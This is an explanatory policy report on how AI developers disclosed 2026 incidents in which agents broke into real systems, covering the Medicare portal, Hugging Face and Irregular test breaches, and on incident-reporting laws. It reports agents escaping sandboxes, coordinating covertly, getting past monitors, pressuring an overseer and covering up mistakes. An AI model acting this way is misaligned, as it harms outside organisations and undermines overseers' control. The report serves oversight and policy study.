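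Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead to altered or softened findings, while others hope that it will bring the centre more money and influence. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders are unlikely to notice if its findings change. The article contrasts this secrecy with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data. The comparison is imperfect, because a full record of an AI model breaking into a network could help someone copy the attack, whereas crash data doesn't help anyone cause a crash.

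Britain's AI Security Institute deals with that problem by publishing results with details removed. In February 2024 it said it would release some of its results, leave out commercially or security-sensitive information, and keep its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. Its first results, in May 2024, identified the five models tested only by colour, so readers could see what the technology could do in general but not which company's safeguards were weak.

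By April 2026 the institute was naming the models it evaluated. Its evaluation of Mythos Preview let outsiders check one of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding the model, without giving them instructions for an attack. A confidential NSA review of the same model could have reached the same conclusion, but outsiders could not have used it to check Anthropic's reason.

The British approach still depends on trust, since the institute decides what to leave out and needs companies' cooperation to test models early. The institute has no power to stop a company from selling a model, whereas the US government has shown that it can do so at ninety minutes' notice and therefore has more to explain. After a company releases a covered model, the government could publish a summary, probably one page for a model such as Astra, giving the dates of the review, the kinds of ability it tested, the overall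 result and any conditions it set.

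## AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026: who was told, and when

In 2026 several AI developers discovered that agents they were still training or testing had broken into outsiders' computer systems. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser. Some of these agents were taking hacking tests, but nobody had asked any of them to break into a real outsider's system. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such events, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), so the developers mostly decided for themselves when to tell the system's owner, a government and the public.

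### Five incidents and their dates

- In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.
- In July OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.
- In May Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test by the security firm Irregular.
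- In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.
- In May and August an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website, after the practice form it was supposed to use failed to load.

The last two cases weren't break-ins. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) thinks the visa forms look like what new federal guidance calls a control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set.

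| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Affected party heard | Government heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Knew by 16 July | EU's AI Office, date unknown | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | Date unknown | Date unknown | 18 September, after a press inquiry |
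| Anthropic, police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October (city police) | 9 October, from the police |
| Anthropic, visa forms | May and August | Unknown | Date unknown | Date unknown | October, from Anthropic |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage. The police dates come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). In three of the five cases the affected party was part of a government, so one message counted as notice to both the affected party and the government.

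Reported dates for the Medicare breach differ by a month. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated it to 18 July, while Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) gives June. The most detailed timeline, in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, draws on documents that the government tabled in parliament. It puts the breach between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. The July date is probably a mistake. OpenAI's email arrived on 10 September, 84 days after the American date or 83 after the Australian one.

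### How 97 days passed in Australia

The public heard about the Medicare breach 97 days after it happened, counting in Australian dates. OpenAI apparently didn't notice the breach for the first 54 days. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later.

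For the remaining 14 days, the report was with the Australian government. OpenAI had sent its email at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September, and officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. KBIA reports that until then, the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had been doing.

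Albanese then spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by phone and told reporters that the company had taken "way too long". He also called the way it gave notice unacceptable. Both complaints seem fair, although his own officials took nine days to tell his office.

The information wasn't very sensitive. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. But the agent had read parts of the server's internal program files and created a small test file on it, so a criminal who found the same flaw might have done more. The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach.

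### Why the notices were late

Most of the delay came before developers noticed the incidents. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip and nine more to tell the police. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident does not shorten the time before discovery, and could even give developers a reason not to look.

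The affected parties didn't do much better. Australian agencies hadn't detected the Medicare portal breach before OpenAI told them, and Albanese said an inquiry would look into why. In Philadelphia, the police's system had flagged the tip as spam, which kept it from investigators but gave nobody a reason to suspect an AI developer. Only Hugging Face noticed an intrusion and announced it before the developer had worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

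Developers also prefer to finish investigating before disclosing an incident. According to OpenAI's later explanation, this accounts for most of the 29 days it took. It may also account for Anthropic's nine days, though Anthropic used that time to stop the automated test and add a check to future tests as well.

The effect of legal caution on disclosure is harder to measure. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those details would help other developers prevent the next incident, but they would also help anyone suing or prosecuting the company. The legal risk is real, since Albanese said the Australian inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. But nothing published about these five incidents shows a company's lawyers holding back a notice.

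Concern for their reputation gives companies an obvious reason to delay disclosure, but the clearest written evidence of such worries comes from the Australian government, because Senator Fatima Payman requested its messages and received almost 100 pages. On 18 September an aide to the responsible minister asked whether OpenAI was going to report the breach publicly. Garrett McDonald, the head of information security at Services Australia, said he would seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing about it without "mutual agreement". The next day someone from the minister's office suggested briefing the country's AI Safety Institute early the following week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

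These messages show that an affected party can want silence as much as the developer does. The officials had a decent reason to want a few days, since their technicians were still checking how far the agent had got, and the messages don't show them hiding the breach for good. OpenAI's and Google's internal messages might be similar, but no parliament has published them.

### When Google knew

Gemini's breaches of three companies during security tests stayed out of the news for about four months. Google apparently didn't know about them for roughly the first two, although the headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says that Google kept them quiet for months.

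The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular says it told the developers in late July. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* (2026) reports that Google gives the same date for when it found out. If that date is right, Google stayed silent for about seven weeks before it confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about them. Late July is the best available date, but both companies would look worse if Google had known earlier, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

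Google says that during this period it notified the authorities and made sure the three companies knew, but it hasn't named the companies or said when it did either. It may have promptly told everyone who needed to act and left out only the public, but nobody outside Google can establish this without the dates.

Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* gives two reasons for Google's silence. Google didn't count the incidents as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, because Gemini stopped once it detected that it had entered real systems. Google also thought the breaches didn't warrant public disclosure because they had done the companies no harm.

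The first reason has some merit. The test had given Gemini a fictional company to attack that happened to share its name with a real one, and Gemini guessed a password for the real company's service. In two other runs, it found other companies' login details in public repositories and used them. A model that mistakes real systems for part of an exercise is less alarming than one that recognises they are real and continues. But Google was relying on its own interpretation of the model's behaviour, which outsiders couldn't check because they didn't know about the incidents.

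The second reason would justify silence about many break-ins. The three companies can judge better than Google whether they were harmed, but nobody can ask them because they are anonymous.

Irregular offered another defence, that the incident was not materially separate from the issue other developers had already reported. It had also run tests for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and all four developers' models had breached outside systems because of the same weakness in the tests. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, notes that Google was the last to disclose. The public already knew about the weakness by September, but people who had read the other three companies' announcements could reasonably have concluded that Gemini wasn't involved, and Google's silence became more misleading the longer it waited.

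Anthropic faced nearly the same decision as Google but chose to disclose, announcing on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during these tests. It argued on its website, as quoted in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, that safety testing happens before release "precisely because we don't yet know" what a model can do. Anthropic's incidents weren't identical to Google's, but its announcement shows that a developer could publish within days of Irregular's warning.

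### OpenAI's reporting framework and its apology

On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, along with a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment. The framework covers cases where models act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. According to Mother Jones, the first six reports included cases of models covering up mistakes, making up data and moving files onto the open internet.

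The framework also sets time limits for publishing incidents. According to the Australian aide's email summary of news coverage, OpenAI would have six business days for those that were "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. The email gives no limit for longer investigations, and OpenAI apparently decides which incidents are ready.

The effect of a 12-business-day deadline for publication depends on when it starts. If it had started on 12 August, when the Medicare breach was already in OpenAI's records, it would have ended on 28 August. OpenAI would then have published almost four weeks before Albanese did, and before telling Services Australia, while the portal was still online with the flaw in it. So a deadline is useful only if the affected party is told first and has time to fix the flaw.

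OpenAI later apologised for its handling of the Australian case. Fischer and Presta report that it admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. The admission concerns private notice to the affected agency, which the time limits in the aide's email don't cover.

The framework commits OpenAI to reporting some behaviour that harmed nobody, which Google did not think necessary. But it is voluntary. OpenAI wrote the categories, investigates its own models and decides when a report is finished, so outsiders have to find out some other way about incidents that OpenAI has missed or misjudged.

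### What outsiders brought to light

Hugging Face published its account of the July attack on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. It could hardly have named OpenAI's agents with confidence, because OpenAI itself didn't conclude that they were probably responsible until 20 July. The announcement may or may not have prompted OpenAI to investigate, but it meant that OpenAI could no longer decide whether the public would hear of the attack. In the following weeks, several rival developers disclosed incidents of their own.

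OpenAI allowed METR, an AI evaluation organisation, to investigate the attack, and both published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It thought they did so mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face could not have learned that from its own servers, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records, which METR could see only with OpenAI's permission.

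Other testers have published without waiting for the developer. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute revealed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of the institute's tests. A congressional oversight letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. The disclosure also exposed a problem in the institute's own work.

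Journalists and legislators brought out facts that the companies had left out. ABC News obtained OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which shows what the company told the agency and how. In the United States, members of Congress asked Anthropic on 10 August whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic's reply didn't address the question and asked who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The answer would help establish whether the developers really couldn't have known earlier.

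The research lab Transluce found data on the open web that revealed new details of what OpenAI's agents had been doing on US government websites, and took it to the company. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and with Census Bureau data, according to WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure*. OpenAI said the information was public and that it had found no sign of a compromise.

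The same day, Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried a rudimentary hack on a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce described further activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at state government websites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York.

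Transluce itself said that some of that activity was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI". Outside researchers may find evidence on the open web that an automated visitor tried a password, but the developer has the logs that would show which model it was and what task it had. This kind of search would also have missed any agent that left no trace on the open web. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had hacked RubyGems, a service for sharing software packages, four months earlier.

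### Tens of thousands of unpublished incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models got past monitors and other safeguards, according to a late September Axios report cited by Mother Jones. Axios's unnamed sources said that most of the results weren't public and that the incidents weren't known to have caused tangible harm.

The figure is plausible, but it doesn't mean tens of thousands of break-ins at real organisations. Companies deliberately try to provoke such behaviour in internal safety tests, and a model that disables a monitor in one of these tests may count as one incident, as may an agent that enters a government server. OpenAI's review also covered billions of runs, so even 50,000 incidents could be a very small fraction of them.

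OpenAI had published only six reports under its framework by then. If there are tens of thousands of candidates, readers can't tell whether those six were the worst, the most typical or the least embarrassing. Altman confirmed an "extensive and ongoing" review but gave no number. The developers could publish totals by seriousness and by whether the model had reached a real system, without fully investigating every case or helping attackers.

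### Waiting for the facts or warning people early

Developers have good reasons to investigate before warning anyone. A developer that finds a strange request in its logs may not know whether the agent got in, or even whether the agent was its own. OpenAI warns that its notices to organisations don't necessarily mean that a security incident took place. Hundreds of uncertain warnings would make work for people who already receive many false alarms, and who might learn to ignore the warnings.

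A complete report is also easier to act on. OpenAI could tell Services Australia how the agent had made the server carry out its instructions, and the agency still needed five days to confirm the flaw. If OpenAI had reported only a vague suspicion, the agency might have taken longer or given up. Early public statements can also easily be wrong. In the first day's coverage of the Medicare case, the reported breach dates differed by a month.

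But most of these are reasons to be careful about what a notice claims, and a developer can send a short notice that admits what it doesn't know. On 12 August OpenAI could have told Services Australia which server its agent had entered and when, and asked the agency to preserve its logs. If the agency had then responded as quickly as it did in September, it would have taken the portal offline about four weeks earlier.

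Early notice can also improve the investigation. The developer's logs show what the agent sent, while the affected party's logs show how the server responded and whether anyone else has used the same security hole. Services Australia checked its own logs to see whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described. Many organisations delete such records after a few months, so if a developer delays notice that long to perfect its own account, the affected party may be unable to check it.

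The public can usually wait a little longer, because attackers can also read a public notice about an unrepaired flaw. Hugging Face still published within days, without knowing who had attacked it. By August, publication probably posed little danger to the three companies that Gemini entered, since Google said the model had stopped and Google did not have to name the companies.

Speed also depends on whom the developer contacts. OpenAI had a team in Australia, which the country's signals intelligence agency contacted on 16 September to find out more. If someone on that team had phoned Services Australia on 10 September, it wouldn't have needed 36 hours to find the email.

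## Incident reporting rules: what officials must be told and what the public may read

OpenAI could take 29 days to write to Services Australia because no law clearly gave it a deadline. California's law on reporting AI incidents is in force, those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's since August 2026. But these laws define incidents so narrowly that the break-ins of 2026 may well fall outside them, and the officials who receive the reports can keep them from the public.

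### What developers must report

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the developer of a frontier model must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. An event counts if it fits one of four descriptions:

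- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. Catastrophic means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
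- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, use the same definition but shorten the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Developers therefore have less room than in California to argue that they must finish an investigation before reporting.

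The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and sometimes to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

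| | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Anonymised annual totals from January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Anonymised annual totals from January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state's emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Anonymised annual totals from January 2029 |
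| EU AI Act | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code | No regular publication |

New York and Illinois have the same 24-hour rule as California for imminent danger to life.

A developer can satisfy the state laws without telling officials much. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The state fines are small for large companies. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

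### What the public may read

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The California Legislature justified its exemption by saying that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is good while engineers are still repairing a security hole but much weaker a year later, and the exemption has no end date.

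The public will get annual totals instead. California's first are due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Making them both anonymous and informative will be hard, because only a few companies train models this large. If the office describes an incident in useful detail, readers may guess whose model it was.

Developers must also publish some documents themselves, including their plans for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model. They can redact these to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers therefore usually know that something is missing, which makes it a shallow secret, but they aren't told when an individual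 incident report exists.

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. From 2028, an auditor will see the unredacted documents, and the developer will publish the findings with redactions. State officials are entitled only to this redacted version.

None of the three laws requires anyone to warn an organisation whose systems a model has broken into. If the Medicare breach had counted as a critical safety incident, California's deadline for reporting it would have been 27 August at the latest, because OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August. The report would have gone to an emergency office in California, which could have passed it to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Services Australia might still not have learned of the breach until it received its email.

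### Whether the Hugging Face break-in counts

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by escaping from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the attack arguably didn't meet the definition that the three states share.

The attack fails three of the four descriptions because nobody died or suffered an injury and the damage came nowhere near $1 billion. That leaves deception, which has several parts:

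- **The agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls.** They bypassed its restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means of completing the task, without trying to hide anything. METR later found that supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, which makes it easier to argue that they subverted controls. It doesn't prove that they deceived anyone.
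- **It must have happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, but apparently hadn't designed the test to make them deceive the company or attack a real business. This condition is arguably met.
- **The behaviour must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest part to establish, because the attack did limited financial harm and is a long way from mass injury.

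The case for counting it is a little stronger than they suggest. California's act lists an unsupervised cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control as possible routes to catastrophe, and the agents arguably did both. But a prosecutor would have to show that the episode demonstrated a greater risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably dispute that.

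The definition is also circular. The developer has to report the details of an incident only if the model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, but officials need those details to judge whether either is true. California's first annual report could therefore truthfully list no critical safety incidents, despite the break-ins of 2026.

The EU's definition has a similar gap. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta note that the attack arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding. The code of practice also mentions such breaches, so OpenAI's voluntary commitment was clearer than its legal duty.

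Under general American laws, too, a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if the behaviour has harmed neither investors nor consumers and exposed no personal data. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states also require notice when certain kinds of personal data leak.

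### The Commission's investigation of OpenAI

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the Commission anyway. In Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), a Commission official says that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported their incidents to the Commission before making them public. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day. If the official is right, the Commission heard within about a day, well within the code's five-day limit.

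According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged the content of OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in October that the investigation covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. Punto Informatico reports that the AI Office asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. When Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* described these requests, the office hadn't found any breach of the AI Act, and it wasn't public whether it had made them as simple requests or by formal decision.

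The companies may argue that the act doesn't apply, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. A Commission official said the exemption ends once a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market. That reading makes practical sense, since Hugging Face's problem was the same whether or not the model was for sale. But a court might decide that the act exempts such testing and that legislators would have to change the law to cover it.

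Another incident shows how little the public can learn from a confidential report. On 4 September researchers revealed that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used DseWiki, a German website for programmers, as a message board. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) gives the researchers' count as 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. The agents were allowed to read the site but not write on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* reports that OpenAI disputed some of the researchers' interpretations.

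Three days later a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report about DseWiki, but wouldn't say when. OpenAI may have reported the episode as soon as it noticed, or only when it knew the researchers were about to publish. The date would help the public judge whether the reporting rule works, and probably wouldn't help an attacker.

The AI Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and security interests in the information companies submit. They also let the Commission share information with governments outside the EU that have made suitable confidentiality agreements, so officials in Washington could learn details withheld from European citizens. If the AI Office isn't satisfied with a company's answers, it can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

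### Federal definitions and the demand for immediate notice

In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI developers that they must immediately disclose to the government incidents involving their models. The demand apparently had no statute behind it. At its first formal meeting, the force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

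The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Hoefer explains that a control incident occurs when an agent breaks its operator's limits without being instructed to, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. The definition excludes events in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, for example by hiding commands in a web page.

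The Hugging Face attack easily fits this definition. OpenAI had tried to deny the agents internet access, and they broke out without being told to. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. If a monitor had shut down an agent while it was looking for a way out, that would probably have been a near-miss.

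The agencies ask developers to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause of an incident, and strengthen controls before restarting a system. Developers can report incidents and near-misses to all three agencies. They can also ignore the federal definition, which would cover most of the useful cases, while the binding state laws define incidents so narrowly that they cover very few.

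Other governments also want to hear sooner. On 13 October Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said that his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later OpenAI's Chris Lehane promised to do so once the company was confident that an incident had occurred. He gave no deadline, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. His wording might allow another delay like the one in the Medicare case, though he accepted that the company should have been much faster.

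Lehane also observed that some governments want a deep analysis and others want to be told immediately. The EU's code accommodates both with a quick first report and a final one later. Arnold and Llerena suggest the same two-stage approach when a full report would distract people from containing the incident.

OpenAI lets the organisations affected by incidents in its ongoing review decide whether to be named. If they prefer anonymity, it publishes a general account of what it found and did. This helps a hospital avoid revealing a weakness to other attackers, but its patients, who may have more at stake than its managers, don't get a say. Breach laws would usually require that patients be told if an AI agent exposed their medical records, but they might never find out if it only disrupted the appointments system.

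### What developers tell one another

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to share some information about threats in confidence. The forum's slides for a May workshop, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list three subjects: flaws in AI models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

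This kind of sharing could work well for a problem like the weakness in Irregular's security tests. If one of the four affected developers had noticed the weakness early, that developer could have warned the other three without revealing it to attackers. But a company that learns of a danger this way doesn't have to tell the public or a regulator. The forum isn't involved in mandatory reporting, and in its slides it warns policymakers against rules that would inadvertently make sharing information trigger a duty to report.

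The warning is reasonable, because if telling a competitor about a flaw also started a 72-hour deadline, a company's lawyers might advise it to keep quiet. But completely separating sharing from reporting would allow six companies to know about a serious danger that no government knew about. Policymakers could protect the sharing itself and still require a report when the facts meet the legal definition, however the company learned them.

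### Candour and the aviation model

An engineer may write a franker account of an incident if she expects only a few officials to read it. But the public then depends on those officials to understand the report and act on it. If the developer publishes the same account, outside experts can look for mistakes, but anyone suing the developer can use her admissions in court.

The state laws don't fully resolve this, even for confidential reports. An exemption from public records requests doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own documents. In Illinois, the attorney general receives the reports and is also the only person who can sue for the civil penalties. A cautious company might therefore send only the "short and plain statement."

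American aviation has a more developed solution. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood when they could descend and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a database.

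In aviation, the identity of someone who reports a mistake stays secret if the mistake did no damage. When there is an accident, however, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes its findings. Nobody may use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although courts can still hear the underlying facts.

AI regulators could copy that division. A developer would report near-misses in confidence, without penalty for what it admitted. If an agent entered an outsider's system, independent investigators would publish an account after engineers had fixed the vulnerability. Courts could still obtain the developer's logs, so it couldn't escape responsibility just by reporting.

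The comparison with aviation has limits. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from so many people that removing a name usually hides the pilot, but there are so few frontier AI developers that it often won't hide the company. A pilot also risks her own career by reporting, whereas an AI company might use the protection to excuse carelessness that saved it money. Protection would therefore suit individual engineers better than companies, and it should exclude deliberate violations, as it does in aviation.

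NASA also can't punish pilots, which is the main reason they trust it with their mistakes. Two of the agencies that receive the new federal reports would find it harder to earn that trust. The NSA decides which models fall under the government's unpublished testing framework, and NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which suspended access to two of Anthropic's models in June. A developer might worry that an honest account of a near-miss would delay its next release. An agency with no power over releases could collect the reports and pass on the lessons without naming the company.

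### Whistleblowers

If a company doesn't report a danger, or officials receive a report and do nothing, an employee may be the only person who can tell anyone else. California prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who disclose a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

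Large developers must also let employees raise concerns anonymously and send them monthly updates on the company's response. If an employee sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Illinois has similar protections against retaliation. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, though the state's general labour law protects some of them.

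The Californian protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the test network might be the first to see an agent enter a hospital's system and still not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would help her if she reasonably believed the company had broken the law, but it isn't clear that the company has done so in an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

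The act doesn't protect disclosures to the press, either, so it wouldn't cover the whistleblower in *AI 2027*. The EU's whistleblower rules, by contrast, can protect someone who goes public after reporting to the authorities and getting no adequate response, or who reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

Sending employees to officials first makes sense because an employee may misjudge the danger or publish details that help attackers. But reporting to officials does little good if they are the ones keeping the secret. California's act also does not apply wherever it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. If such a contract required silence about an incident, an employee might not know whether the act still protected her until a court decided.

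## What secrecy and candour do to public trust: the evidence

State laws keep reports of AI incidents from the public mainly so that attackers can't learn from them. Officials who withhold bad news often also believe that people would panic if told, and that people will keep trusting an official who sounds reassuring. Roslin feared panic when she hid the existence of human-looking Cylons from the fleet. Researchers have tested both beliefs, mostly in studies of fires, vaccines and beef.

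### Whether people panic

In *Panic* (2002), the sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed nearly fifty years of research on disasters. He used "panic" to mean fear that leads people to do reckless things to save themselves, often at other people's expense. He concluded that people in disasters are often terrified but rarely panic, and that they commonly help strangers.

One of Clarke's examples is the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people. When staff told the about 1,200 people in the club's Cabaret Room to leave, most filed calmly towards two side exits. Some screamed and pushed once the smoke and flames came in, but they didn't shove weaker people aside to get out. Clarke thinks that panic probably caused none of the deaths, and that more people would have escaped if they had felt a sense of urgency sooner. In a case like this, an official who played down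 the danger to keep everyone calm would have made things worse.

E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, told Clarke that its researchers had done nearly 700 field studies and that he could think of only a very few marginal cases of panic. This is one expert's judgement, and Clarke admits nobody has surveyed enough disasters to give a proper statistic. But survivors' accounts may exaggerate how common panic is. After an airliner crashed in Arkansas in 1999, one passenger said "panic set in", then described helping to pull an exit open and letting at least seven people out before him.

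Officials' fear of panic can do harm. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, company representatives tried to keep people calm by not telling them how serious it was. They also didn't tell the government officials who might have had to order an evacuation. Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, suggest that people in power can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive", so it's better evidence that these things can happen than that they happen often.

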